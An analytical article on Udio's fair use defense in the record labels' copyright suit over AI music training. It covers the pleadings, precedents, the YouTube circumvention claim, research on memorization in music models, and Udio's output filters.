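# Udio's fair use defense and its August 2024 answer to the record labels

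## The lawsuit and Udio's two replies

Udio is an online service that generates music with artificial intelligence. A user types a description of a song, optionally adding lyrics, and the service returns two audio files within seconds. Uncharted Labs, a New York company, runs it. Former researchers from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, launched the first public version on April 10, 2024. At first it was free for up to 600 files a month, and on May 8 the company began selling subscriptions at $10 to $30 a month.

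On June 24, 2024, eleven weeks after the launch, record companies from the three major music groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Uncharted Labs in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, accusing it of copying their recordings to train Udio's model. Udio's main defense is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. The company replied publicly in a June post on its website, then responded in court with a 40-page filing on August 1. Universal and Warner have since settled, but Sony has not. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings to Udio* (2026) describes Sony's case as one that could set a precedent for every AI music company.

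### What the labels alleged

Twelve record companies brought the suit: two from Universal, three from Sony and seven from Warner. Their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), led both this suit and a parallel one against Udio's rival Suno. According to the law firm Hueston Hennigan, record labels had never before sued AI companies for infringing their sound recordings.

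Training a model on a recording requires copying it first, and the labels made the narrow claim that copying it without permission is infringement, whatever the model later produces. They pleaded one count for recordings made since February 15, 1972 and another for older ones, which a separate federal statute protects. They also listed Udio outputs that resembled well-known songs, but only as evidence that the songs had gone into the training data. The labels expressly stated in the complaint that they were "not . . . alleging that these outputs themselves infringe", which Udio's lawyers have emphasized heavily.

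The restraint stems from what record labels own. A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. The composition copyright covers the notes, chords and lyrics, and a music publisher usually owns or administers it. The sound recording copyright covers one recorded performance, and a record label usually owns it. If a songwriter writes a song and two bands record it, three copyrights exist, one in the song and one in each recording.

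Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) responds to an example in which the labels gave Udio the lyrics of "My Way" with a prompt that hinted at Frank Sinatra, and reported an output with melodic similarities to his recording. Udio replied that a melody belongs to the composition rather than the recording, that two publishers outside the lawsuit apparently own this composition, and that hundreds of other recordings of the song contain the same tune. The copyright in a recording is also weaker than most. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone imitate the sounds of a recording, provided they make the new recording independently, which is how Taylor Swift could re-record her old albums while someone else owned the originals. Labels suing over recordings alone would therefore struggle to win by showing that Udio's outputs sound like theirs. They have a more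 promising claim over the copies made during training, because they can allege that Udio duplicated the recordings themselves.

### The public statement and the answer

The public statement, Udio's *AI and the Future of Music*, appeared in June, just after the labels sued. It does not mention the lawsuit or the labels, or use the words "fair use". Udio compared its model to a student who listens to music and studies scores, and wrote that the model had learned from "a large collection of recorded music", without indicating whose. Udio said that the purpose of training is to grasp musical ideas that nobody owns, and that filters keep the model from reproducing copyrighted works or artists' voices. The rest is about musicians who already use the tool and synthesizers, drum machines and other inventions that musicians once feared.

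The answer of August 1 is Udio's formal response to the complaint. In an American civil case, the defendant goes through the complaint paragraph by paragraph and admits each allegation, denies it, or says it lacks the knowledge to do either, which counts as a denial. The defendant then lists its affirmative defenses, which are reasons it should not be liable even if it did what the plaintiffs allege.

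Udio's lawyers opened the answer with a twelve-page preliminary statement that reads more like a brief. It describes how the model works, argues that copying in the course of a technical process is fair use when the final product does not infringe, discusses the history of Section 114(b), and accuses the labels of using their copyrights to suppress competition. Most of the arguments people associate with Udio's defense come from this statement.

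Udio's responses to the complaint's 109 paragraphs are much drier. Udio admitted that it built the model by showing a program "a vast amount of different kinds of sound recordings", that it gathered them from publicly available sources, and that it charges many of its users. It denied that any similarity between an output and a label's recording reveals what the model trained on. It said it lacked enough knowledge to admit or deny dozens of other allegations.

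Twelve affirmative defenses follow, and the preliminary statement argues for only two of them, fair use and copyright misuse. (Section 114(b), for all the space it gets earlier, is not on the list.) The other ten take a sentence or so each:

- The complaint states no valid claim.
- The labels lost their rights through waiver, estoppel or delay.
- Udio had an express or implied license.
- The labels do not own some of the works, or copyright does not protect them.
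- Any copying was trivial.
- Any infringement was innocent, so damages could be as low as $200 per work.
- The time limit for suing has run out on some of the remedies.
- The labels suffered no provable injury.
- They have not made a case for an injunction.
- Some of their copyright registrations are invalid.

Defendants tend to plead every defense they might later want, so the length of Udio's list shows little about how strong it thinks each defense is. For instance, Udio gives no facts to support its license defense.

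Fair use carries most of the weight. The Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts look at whether the use is commercial, and at whether it does something new with the work or merely stands in for it.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works such as music get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. The amount and substantiality of what the copier took, in relation to the work as a whole.
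4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Udio's fair use defense is three sentences long and does not discuss the four fair use factors. Neither does the preliminary statement, which relies on earlier cases about copying within a technical process. Sony Music's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a second lawsuit, discusses all four factors and argues that none favors Udio.

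### From "assuming without admitting" to "presumably included"

Before the suit, Udio would not confirm what it had trained on. In letters to the labels, it argued that its use of the training data would be fair even "assuming without admitting" that the RIAA's suppositions about the data were correct. The complaint quoted those letters, and Udio acknowledged in its answer that it had written them.

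Udio's lawyers went further in the preliminary statement, writing that the many recordings in the training data "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs". They still disputed the labels' attempt to identify those recordings from the model's outputs, arguing that an output resembling "My Way" cannot show which of the song's hundreds of recordings the model had processed. But they added that the case was not a "whodunnit", that many Universal recordings were probably in the data, and that the labels could search all of it in discovery, when each side must open its evidence to the other.

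The concession probably did Udio little harm. Discovery would have exposed the training data anyway, and Udio had little to gain from pretending it might not have copied recordings when it planned to argue that the copying was lawful. The concession was also guarded. By saying "presumably", Udio avoided admitting that it had copied any particular recording, and the sentence appears in the argumentative part of the filing. In the numbered responses, which are its formal admissions and denials, Udio never conceded that it had used the labels' recordings.

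Sony Music quoted the sentence again in July 2026 as proof that Udio had "admitted the essential facts", and complained in the same paragraph that Udio still refused to identify the specific recordings.

### Settlements and a second lawsuit

Universal left the case first. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that Universal announced a settlement on October 29, 2025, and a license for a new subscription service that Udio would train on licensed music. Warner settled in November, also with a license. The formal dismissals are dated November 5 for Universal and November 25 for Warner. Udio then signed licenses with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, in January 2026, with the publisher Kobalt in April, and with the National Music Publishers' Association in June.

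In October 2025, shortly before the settlements, the labels amended their complaint to add a claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's technical protections to download recordings. Udio asked the court to dismiss that claim, and Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on April 15, 2026. Udio filed its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026) on April 29.

This April answer keeps all twelve defenses, repeats the ones on fair use and misuse word for word, and adds two that apply only to the YouTube claim. It omits the preliminary statement, the history of Section 114(b), and the concession that the data "presumably included" the labels' recordings. Udio still acknowledges that it once wrote "assuming without admitting". It also admits, for the first time in a pleading, that it took training audio from YouTube.

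By then Sony did not have to rely on Udio's account of the training data, because its side had been able to inspect the data since March 20, 2025, in secured rooms at the offices of Udio's lawyers. Sony ran the data through a matching process with Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings by comparing an audio file's fingerprint, a compact digital signature, with those of known recordings. An output's resemblance to a song can come from any version of that song, but a fingerprint match in the training files identifies a particular recording, which answers the objection Udio had raised over "My Way". Sony Music says the analysis identified hundreds of thousands of its works.

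On May 22, 2026, Sony asked to add 30,442 of them to the 333 works then in the case. Hellerstein refused on June 29. He wrote that document discovery was nearly over and that so many new works would require substantial further review and materially change the case. He added that Sony could still pursue the other recordings elsewhere. Sony did so on July 20, when it and nine affiliated labels filed the second lawsuit, over 30,117 recordings.

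Udio answered that suit on August 27. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’* reports that the company again pleaded fair use, misuse of market power, a lack of provable injury and innocent infringement. Udio also pleaded a lack of knowledge about the fingerprint matches and denied them on that basis. That plea is ordinary at this stage, but it is a little awkward for Udio, which has itself hired Audible Magic to watermark its outputs and to stop users from uploading music they do not own.

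### The sums at stake

US copyright law lets a successful plaintiff claim statutory damages, a sum for each infringed work, without proving actual loss. The maximum is $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Udio pleads that any infringement was innocent, which would allow the court to award as little as $200 per work.

| | Works | At $200 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's original case | 333 | $66,600 | $49,950,000 |
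| Sony's second suit | 30,117 | $6,023,400 | $4,517,550,000 |

Both columns are extremes. Damages would be as low as the first only if Udio lost on fair use but persuaded the court that it had no reason to think it was infringing. To reach the higher figure, Sony would have to prove willfulness and win the maximum on every recording. The number of works could also shrink, since Udio disputes Sony's ownership and some of the registrations. The YouTube claim could add up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, or about $75 million if a court counted one act per recording in the second suit.

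The number of works matters about as much as the rate. A worst-case loss in the original case would cost Udio about $50 million. Udio, which describes itself as having "millions of dollars in funding", might conceivably be able to pay that, though it could hardly pay $4.5 billion. Hellerstein's refusal kept the larger figure out of the original case, but Udio has faced it in the second suit since July 20.

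### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on whether Udio's training was fair use. Both sides are expected to ask for summary judgment, a decision by the judge without a trial, but the timing is unclear because the court has adjourned all conferences in the original case without setting a new date. Judge Jeannette A. Vargas took over the case from Hellerstein sometime between June 29 and December 1.

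On that day Vargas gave Udio until December 18 to hand over a sample of its logs, the records of what users typed and what the service produced. According to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026), Sony and Udio had jointly asked for the extra time and had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample. The court had already granted ten requests for extensions in the case.

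## The argument that training copies are fair use

Udio's lawyers never set out their fair use argument step by step, but it has roughly this form:

1. The labels complain only of copying inside a technical process, which the public never sees or hears.
2. The music that comes out of the process is lawful.
3. Courts have always excused hidden copying that leads to a lawful product.
4. So training Udio's model on the labels' recordings was fair use.

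There is little dispute about where the copying happened. Udio's fair use argument depends on whether the outputs are as clearly lawful, and the precedents as consistent, as Udio claims.

### Section 114(b) and the outputs

For the first half of the twentieth century, federal copyright law did not protect sound recordings. The record industry lobbied for protection in the 1950s and 1960s, but many in it worried that a new right would expose a band to lawsuits for sounding like another band. In 1971 Congress compromised. It gave owners the right to stop duplication that "directly or indirectly recaptures the actual sounds fixed in the recording", but left everyone free to make "an independent fixation of other sounds", even one that imitates the original. ("Fixation" is the legal term for capturing something in a lasting form, such as a tape or a file.) In 1976 Congress moved the rule to Section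 114(b).

Most copyrights cover close imitations, so a photograph can infringe another photograph that it merely resembles. The copyright in a sound recording does not cover imitations, and the record industry itself wanted that limit. Udio argues that because its outputs are new sounds in old styles, they are "per se lawful" and do not need a fair use defense.

Section 114(b) gives Udio a strong argument against a label that sues over a sound-alike, but it restricts only the copyright in recordings. An output that reproduces a protected melody or lyric could still infringe the composition. The labels declined to sue over Udio's outputs, but that was not a concession that the outputs are lawful.

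The new recording must also be independent. Udio told the court that the 1976 version made no substantive change, but of the two texts it quotes, only the 1976 one requires the new recording to consist "entirely" of independently fixed sounds. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati relied on that word when it held that even a two-second sample needed a license, but the federal appeals court in California rejected that reading in 2016. Udio asserts that its outputs contain no snippets of existing recordings, but whether that is true is a question of fact.

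The meaning of "independent" is less clear for a generative model. When Taylor Swift re-recorded her albums, musicians played the songs again, whereas Udio's model computes audio from patterns it derived from other people's recordings. Udio can argue that the resulting sounds are new wherever the patterns came from, and Sony can reply that a sound computed from its recordings is hardly independent of them. Congress did not have generative models in mind in 1971, and the wording could support either side.

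Section 114(b) also doesn't protect the training copies. A training copy reproduces the actual sounds of an existing recording, and the 1971 law reserved that right to the recording's owner. Udio therefore still needs fair use to defend these copies, and it relies on precedent to make that argument.

### The five precedents

Udio claims that no court has refused to excuse an intermediate copy that served a non-infringing product, "not one single time" in the 233 years since the first US copyright law. It cites five cases.

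| Case | What the defendant copied | What users received | Did the product compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sega v. Accolade (1992) | Code from Sega game cartridges | New games for Sega's console | Yes, with Sega's games |
| Kelly v. Arriba Soft (2003) | A photographer's images from websites | Thumbnails in search results | No |
| A.V. v. iParadigms (2009) | Whole student papers | Reports on how far a new paper matched others | No |
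| Authors Guild v. Google (2015) | Millions of whole library books | Search results and short snippets | No |
| Google v. Oracle (2021) | About 11,500 lines of Java code | Android, with the copied lines in it | Not as a substitute, the Supreme Court concluded |

Google v. Oracle is an odd case for Udio to cite. Google put the copied code in the product it released, so the copying was not intermediate. Udio also says the case involved a "directly competing product", but the Supreme Court ruled for Google partly because it accepted that Android, a system for smartphones, did not replace Oracle's Java software in the market.

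The plagiarism detector and the two search engines fit the description of hidden copying better. Udio's summary of the Google case omits the snippets, although the court closely examined how little of each book they revealed. Udio could fairly answer that if Google may show parts of the books, a company that shows nothing is in a stronger position. But these cases differ from Udio's because none of the three products served the same purpose as the works it copied. A plagiarism detector is not a substitute for reading an essay, whereas people do listen to Udio's songs as music.

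Of the cases Udio cites, Sega v. Accolade is the closest match and the most important to its defense. Accolade, a game maker, privately copied the code in Sega's game cartridges (not an operating system, as Udio says) to learn how to make games run on Sega's console, then sold rival games. The court excused the copying even though it led to competition, and wrote that using copyright to block competitors in this way would run against copyright's purpose.

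But the same court first held that an intermediate copy can infringe even when the final product does not. It excused Accolade because copyright does not protect the functional workings of software, and Accolade could not get at them in machine-readable code without copying it. Udio's argument works only if musical style is equivalent to those workings. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, since nobody owns a style and a program cannot study recordings without copying them. However, a listener can pick up a style by ear, and Udio arguably wanted the quality of the performances as well as their structure.

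Udio's list also omits a case that binds the New York court. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the appeals court for New York held that a Texaco scientist's photocopies of journal articles were not fair use, partly because publishers already sold licenses for such copying. The public never saw those copies either. Udio can distinguish the case because a person made those copies to read, not to process by machine, but the case shows that keeping copies private is not enough to make them fair use.

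### Rulings on AI training since 2024

Udio's claim about the case law was defensible when it filed the answer, but no longer is because of a dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence over legal research. Ross built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Ross's contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 memos for training the system. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. The engine gave them passages from judicial opinions, which are not under copyright.

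In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the fair use question for a jury. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he reversed himself and ruled against Ross. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, he rejected the intermediate-copying defense and distinguished Sega v. Accolade and Google v. Oracle. In his view, those cases involved computer code that programmers had to copy to reach the ideas underneath, while Ross did not need to copy the headnotes for that purpose.

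The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed on September 29, 2026, refusing to excuse hidden copying that led to lawful outputs. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with their owner.

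The decision does not bind the judge in New York, and Udio has a real ground for distinguishing it. Ross's system returned existing text rather than generating new text, while Udio's model produces new audio. That difference might make Udio's use more transformative (the courts' word for a use with a new purpose or character). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

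In another respect Udio is worse placed than Ross, because it copied music and delivers music, while Ross copied summaries and delivered court opinions. But Thomson Reuters could point to law firms that had switched from Westlaw to Ross, and Sony will need its own evidence that Udio takes listeners or licensees away from its recordings.

Two California rulings from June 2025, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, are better for Udio. Authors sued over the use of their books to train language models, and both companies won on the training claims. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate that July, agreed with both judges that training serves a highly transformative purpose. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup stressed that the authors had not alleged infringing outputs, and the labels suing Udio have not alleged them either.

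Udio's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025) overstates the case when it cites the Meta and Anthropic rulings as a "burgeoning consensus" that training is lawful. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, and he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup refused to excuse the company's permanent library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

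In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said it expected some AI training to be fair use and some not. It doubted that training on sound recordings to generate similar expressive work was transformative, and it distinguished such training from the software cases. Courts need not follow the Office, but its reasoning challenges Udio's analogy to those cases.

Other music cases are raising the same issues. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reports that Suno pleaded fair use again in October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing late that month. She complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue. Udio's argument has the same weakness, since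 Udio treats every output as lawful and leaves the court to accept that without evidence.

### Sony's reply on the four factors

In its July 2026 complaint, Sony Music focuses on the four statutory factors rather than on whether hidden copying is special. It starts with purpose. Udio's co-founder David Ding said the aim was music "indistinguishable from music that's created by professional human producers". Udio's current chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, has said over 90 percent of users ask for a song in the style of a favorite artist or song. Sony argues that copying music to make more music for the same listeners, at a profit, is substitution rather than transformation. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which made substitution central to the first factor.

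Sony's best example of Udio's outputs competing in the commercial music market comes from Udio's own 2024 answer. The answer describes "BBL Drizzy", a song that the comedian King Willonius made with Udio. The producer Metro Boomin sampled it, and hundreds of people, including Drake, made tracks over the sample. Udio offered this as evidence of human creativity. Sony, without naming the song, cites it as an admission that the outputs compete in that market.

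Both descriptions seem to me to fit the facts, but the example helps Sony more than Udio probably intended. Producers normally license samples from the recording's owner, which earns labels money. Sony alleges that people who might have licensed a recording can now generate a sound-alike for almost nothing. Here, Metro Boomin, a leading producer, built a track on an AI-generated recording. This is only one example, and it does not show that he would otherwise have licensed anything from Sony.

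Sony devotes little space to the next two factors. Songs are creative works, and Udio copied whole recordings. The precedents Udio cites help it on the amount copied, because Google copied whole books and won. But the ruling for Google depended on its tight limits on what readers could see and on its having a purpose other than supplying books.

The dispute will mostly be over the fourth factor, market harm. One of the two kinds Sony alleges is dilution, in which a large volume of new music takes listeners and royalties from existing recordings even if no single output infringes. Sony takes this theory from Chhabria's opinion and cites a press report that Udio was making ten files a second in 2024, or 864,000 a day. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated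 tracks a day by July 2026. However, these figures measure supply across different services, and many of the tracks may have almost no listeners.

Section 114(b) may give Udio a good reply. If Congress left people free to imitate recordings, competition from imitations is arguably not a harm that the copyright in a recording protects against. Alsup likewise rejected the authors' complaint about competing books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria disagreed with that comparison because a model can produce far more competing works than any schoolchild could. The disagreement matters more in Udio's case than in the cases the two judges decided, because Section 114(b) has no equivalent for books.

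The other alleged harm is lost licensing revenue. Udio now pays for licenses to train on music, so Sony argues that it can hardly deny that a market for them exists. Udio did not ask the labels for permission, but, as Sony points out, its April 2024 terms of service required users to license their uploads for training.

Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the licensing argument when authors made it. They objected that it is circular, because an owner loses a license fee only if the law required a license. The New York court may be more receptive because it is bound by Texaco, which counted lost fees in a market that already existed or was likely to develop. The recent deals make such a market easier to prove than it was in 2024. They are weaker proof that Udio thought it needed permission, because Universal's and Warner's licenses came with settlements, and the Supreme Court held in Campbell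 v. Acuff-Rose (1994) that asking for a license does not count against a fair use defense.

Sony's last complaint alleges that, after training, Udio kept the recordings in a library it can use to train new models and develop new products. The allegation is similar to Alsup's ruling in Bartz, which treated Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use from training. If the court does the same, Udio would need to justify keeping the copies as well as making them.

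There is little evidence of a library so far. Sony alleges the library's function "upon information and belief", which means without firsthand knowledge. Udio told the court in 2024 that it had preserved all the relevant data for discovery, as a company facing a lawsuit must. Evidence that Udio reused the files would therefore help Sony more than evidence that it still has them.

### The copies from YouTube

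Udio has admitted taking training audio from YouTube, which it did with a download tool. A judge may be less willing to excuse copying that began with improper access. Accolade, by comparison, bought the game cartridges it studied. But the larger risk to Udio is the labels' claim under Section 1201 of the Copyright Act that it bypassed YouTube's protections. Section 1201 bans bypassing certain digital locks whether or not the later copying is lawful.

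In its 2025 memorandum, Udio calls the labels' Section 1201 claim a "gambit" to evade fair use, and acknowledges that fair use is presumptively no defense to it. The charge is somewhat plausible because the labels added the claim after the two California rulings. But the claim could be tactical and still be correct, so Udio also had to explain why Section 1201 did not apply.

Udio's argument depends on the difference between access controls and copy controls. An access control, such as a password on a subscription site, keeps people from seeing or hearing a work without authorization. A copy control lets them see or hear the work but not copy it. Section 1201 bans bypassing access controls, but for copy controls it bans only trafficking in the means of bypassing them. Udio argues that anyone can watch YouTube, so whatever stops downloads must be a copy control. It adds that Congress deliberately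 left this gap to preserve fair use, after the labels' trade group had lobbied for a broader ban.

The labels replied that one measure can control both access and copying. They compared YouTube's protection to the encryption on DVDs, which courts have treated as an access control even though anyone who buys a disc can watch it on a licensed player.

Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, let the claim proceed without choosing between these views. He had to accept the labels' factual allegations at that stage, and he found that the complaint did not explain YouTube's measures well enough to classify them. Udio may raise the argument again once there is evidence about how the measures work. He also noted a pending appeal in a similar dispute between the RIAA and Yout, a service for saving online video and audio, and invited both sides to return to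 the question if the appeals court ruled.

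## The claim that the model learns musical ideas and does not copy

Udio has said since 2024 that its model learned how music works and kept none of the recordings it trained on. Udio's fair use defense depends on the model producing new music. If the model can also reproduce pieces of those recordings, Udio can no longer treat every output as lawful, and its comparisons with search engines and game developers become less convincing.

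### Two versions of the claim

In the public statement, Udio wrote that its model had "listened" (the quotation marks are Udio's) to recordings like a student and learned ideas "owned by no one". The company also wrote that it was "completely uninterested" in reproducing its training set.

In its August answer, Udio describes a neural network that derived "statistical insights" from many recordings, such as how drum beats differ between country and hip-hop. Udio wrote that the model "does not store copies of any sound recordings" and does not stitch samples together. The answer does not compare the model to a student, but Sanchez returned to the human comparison in May 2026. In Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*, he likened the model to a small child learning to tell voices from music and traffic, and rejected the idea that it is a huge sampling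 machine.

The analogy between the model and a music student is right about styles and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. But a student who listens to a record doesn't copy it, whereas Udio had to copy recordings before its model could process them. Students also memorize songs, and someone who has learned "My Way" by ear can sing all of it without having a recording in their head.

The statistical version is more careful but has the same gap. "Statistical insights" could mean that country songs often feature a steel guitar, or the exact order of the notes in one chorus. A model could contain no audio files, as Udio says, and still reproduce a passage.

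### How training and generation work

Udio denied much of the labels' account of its training process without giving a full account of its own. However, music generators share a broad design. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, describe two main families: language models that predict compressed audio codes, and diffusion models that turn noise into music. Combined with the labels' allegations and Udio's admissions, their description suggests roughly this sequence:

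1. Udio collects recordings, some of them from YouTube. Downloading them makes copies.
2. Udio cleans the collection. According to the labels, this can mean discarding duplicates and low-quality files and converting the rest to a common format, which makes more copies.
3. An encoder compresses each recording into a shorter series of numbers. Sony Music alleges that this step involves further copies. That seems reasonable, since a matching decoder can turn the numbers back into audio close to the original.
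4. Training software runs the encoded music through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The computer holds the music in memory while this happens.
5. A user types a prompt, the model generates a new series of numbers, and the decoder turns them into sound.

Copying certainly happens at the first step, and almost certainly at the next three. The dispute is over what remains in the parameters after the fourth step, and whether a prompt can make the model reproduce any of it.

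Training rewards the model for accurately predicting or restoring particular recordings, which is a more specific task than understanding musical ideas. A language model receives part of a recording, represented as a sequence of codes, and assigns a probability to each code that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next code, so the penalty reaches zero only if the model predicts the recording with certainty. A diffusion system adds noise to encoded music and penalizes the model for mistakes in removing the noise.

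Learning general patterns works well for reducing these penalties because the same pattern helps with thousands of recordings, but memorizing a particular recording also reduces them. Training therefore doesn't separate musical ideas, which nobody owns, from copyrighted expression.

### Memorization

A model has memorized training material if it retains it closely enough to reproduce parts of it. The labels also accuse Udio of overfitting, which means fitting a model so tightly to its training data that it handles new cases badly. The two often occur together, but a model can produce original music and still have memorized a few songs that appeared many times in its data. Famous songs are obvious candidates because the internet has many covers, live versions and duplicate uploads of them.

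In its 2026 complaint, Sony alleged that Udio's models had "indelibly memorized" its recordings, whether or not the models are overfitted. Sony gave no measurement to support this.

Studies of copying by other music generators show that the results depend heavily on the test. *YuE* (2025), which introduced an open song generator of the same name, reports a memorization test under conditions that make copying more likely. The researchers gave the model 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics, then compared 1,200 training songs with 1,200 generated ones. They used software to score melodic similarity, and the top 1 percent of scores were well below those for known cover versions. The researchers concluded that YuE recombines patterns creatively.

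That is good evidence against wholesale copying, though it might miss occasional copies. The researchers appear to have compared every training song with every generated song, or 1.44 million pairs. The top 1 percent would then be 14,400 scores, of which at most 1,200 could come from a song and its own generated counterpart.

In the same year, Roh and colleagues found copying in the same model, YuE. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) recounts that they got it to replicate songs by giving it the exact lyrics, and that they found users could evade the lyric safeguards on closed services such as Suno. Lyrics are an unusually precise prompt because a full set usually belongs to one song, whereas thousands of songs fit a description like "sad piano ballad".

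An audit in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) is more favorable to Udio's general claim. It examined a model that takes audio prompts instead of text, and found that the outputs rarely reproduced instrument tracks from the training data beyond those the system had already credited as sources. But the researchers listened only to tracks their software had flagged, so they treat their counts as lower bounds. They also left out bass and drums. They caution that memorization depends on the model and its data, so the result does not carry over to a different catalog.

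Developers can reduce copying while a model generates audio. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) introduces a method that steers the model away from memorized content. This changes what users hear but removes nothing from the model's parameters, so the model may still have memorized a recording that its output doesn't reproduce.

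None of this gives a memorization rate for Udio, and Udio has not published one. The law is also unsettled on whether memorized music counts as a copy. A Munich court held in November 2025 that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were reproductions under German law, but that ruling does not bind American courts.

### The safeguards

Udio's descriptions of its safeguards have changed over time, and they cover different stages of the process.

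| Date | What Udio said it had | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Very strong artist filters" | Not specified |
| June 2024, public statement | Filters against reproducing copyrighted works or artists' voices | Outputs |
| August 2024, answer | Measures against prompts containing copyrighted lyrics | Prompts |
| August 2024, answer | Filters for outputs too similar to an existing artist's voice | Outputs |
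| April 2025 | Registration of outputs with Audible Magic | Outputs, once generated |
| August 2026, answer to Sony's second suit | Guardrails against uploading music the user does not own | Uploads |

Udio made its broadest promise in its public statement, which would lead readers to expect it to catch an output that repeated an existing melody or recording. In the answer, Udio claimed only to check the lyrics entered and the voices generated. The wording may be narrower because lawyers have to be able to support the factual claims they sign, or they may simply have chosen two examples.

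Udio did not disclose in either document how similar a voice must be before the filters block it, how often the filters fail, or how it tested them. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filters stop nearly everything or only the most obvious requests.

Udio told the court that it had built the voice filters before releasing the product. But according to the labels' complaint (UMG Recordings, 2024), a user posted a video of Udio imitating a recording artist's voice one week after the April 2024 launch. The post drew a million views, and others replied with their own imitations. The labels say that Udio removed several files within three hours and temporarily closed Manual Mode.

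Udio normally rewrites a user's prompt before passing it to the model, and Manual Mode skips the rewriting. Udio admitted in its answer that it had temporarily closed Manual Mode but gave no reason. If the labels are right that the closure stopped the imitations, the rewriting was probably filtering some of them out, and the model itself could produce voices that Udio did not want users to hear.

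Audible Magic (2025) says that, under its partnership with Udio, it will fingerprint music when Udio generates it and add the fingerprints to a database. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*, streaming services can then recognize a track as Udio's and apply their own rules to it. This helps services that want to label or limit AI music, but it does not stop Udio from generating a close imitation.

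Udio could also check its outputs against Audible Magic's fingerprints of existing recordings. This might catch a stretch of copied audio but would probably miss a familiar tune in a newly generated performance, because each fingerprint identifies one recording.

### Tests of the outputs

Ed Newton-Rex reported his own tests in *Yes… Udio's output resembles copyrighted music, too*, about a week after the launch. He is not a neutral tester, because he runs Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that promotes ethical generative AI, and believes that training on copyrighted music without permission is infringement. But he published transcriptions and his prompts, so readers can check his comparisons.

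In one test, Newton-Rex entered slightly altered lyrics from ABBA's "Dancing Queen". One phrase of the output matched the original's basic melody, its backing harmony except for one missing note, and its rhythm except for one syncopation. Other outputs shared rhythms and chord progressions with the Beatles' "Yesterday". The passages are short, and he acknowledged that chance could explain the similarities, or that Udio might have had licenses.

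Newton-Rex's results on lyrics are harder to attribute to chance. He let Udio write the words, and they included lines from "Yesterday", "Hotel California", Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" and Coldplay's "Yellow". In at least one case, the lyrics appeared even though Udio's filter had recognized and replaced the band's name in the prompt. The safeguard that Udio later described to the court covers lyrics in users' prompts, so it apparently would not catch lyrics that the service generated itself. Newton-Rex did not know whether Udio used another company's language model for the words, so these results are weaker evidence of what the music model had retained.

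The labels ran a larger set of tests for their complaint. They usually supplied a song's lyrics along with details such as its genre and decade, and then compared the melodies:

- Three outputs resembled the Temptations' "My Girl". The labels reported that one had the same chords, a very similar melody and very similar backing vocals.
- Twelve outputs contained portions of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". In one, the labels found a virtually identical melody on every line but one.
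- Several outputs had voices that the labels considered indistinguishable from famous singers, including Bruce Springsteen. An apparent young Michael Jackson came from a request for a male Motown vocal that did not name him.

Udio had already said publicly that the person who made similar imitations of Carey had "exploited a bug" that it had since fixed. In court, it mostly pleaded a lack of knowledge about the individual examples.

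I find the "My Girl" and Carey results the most persuasive because Udio returned the same song repeatedly and, in Carey's case, almost line by line. But they show only that Udio could do this. Sony later described the process as "painstaking trial and error", and the complaint does not give the number of failed attempts, so the tests don't show how often an ordinary user would get such a result.

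### "My Way"

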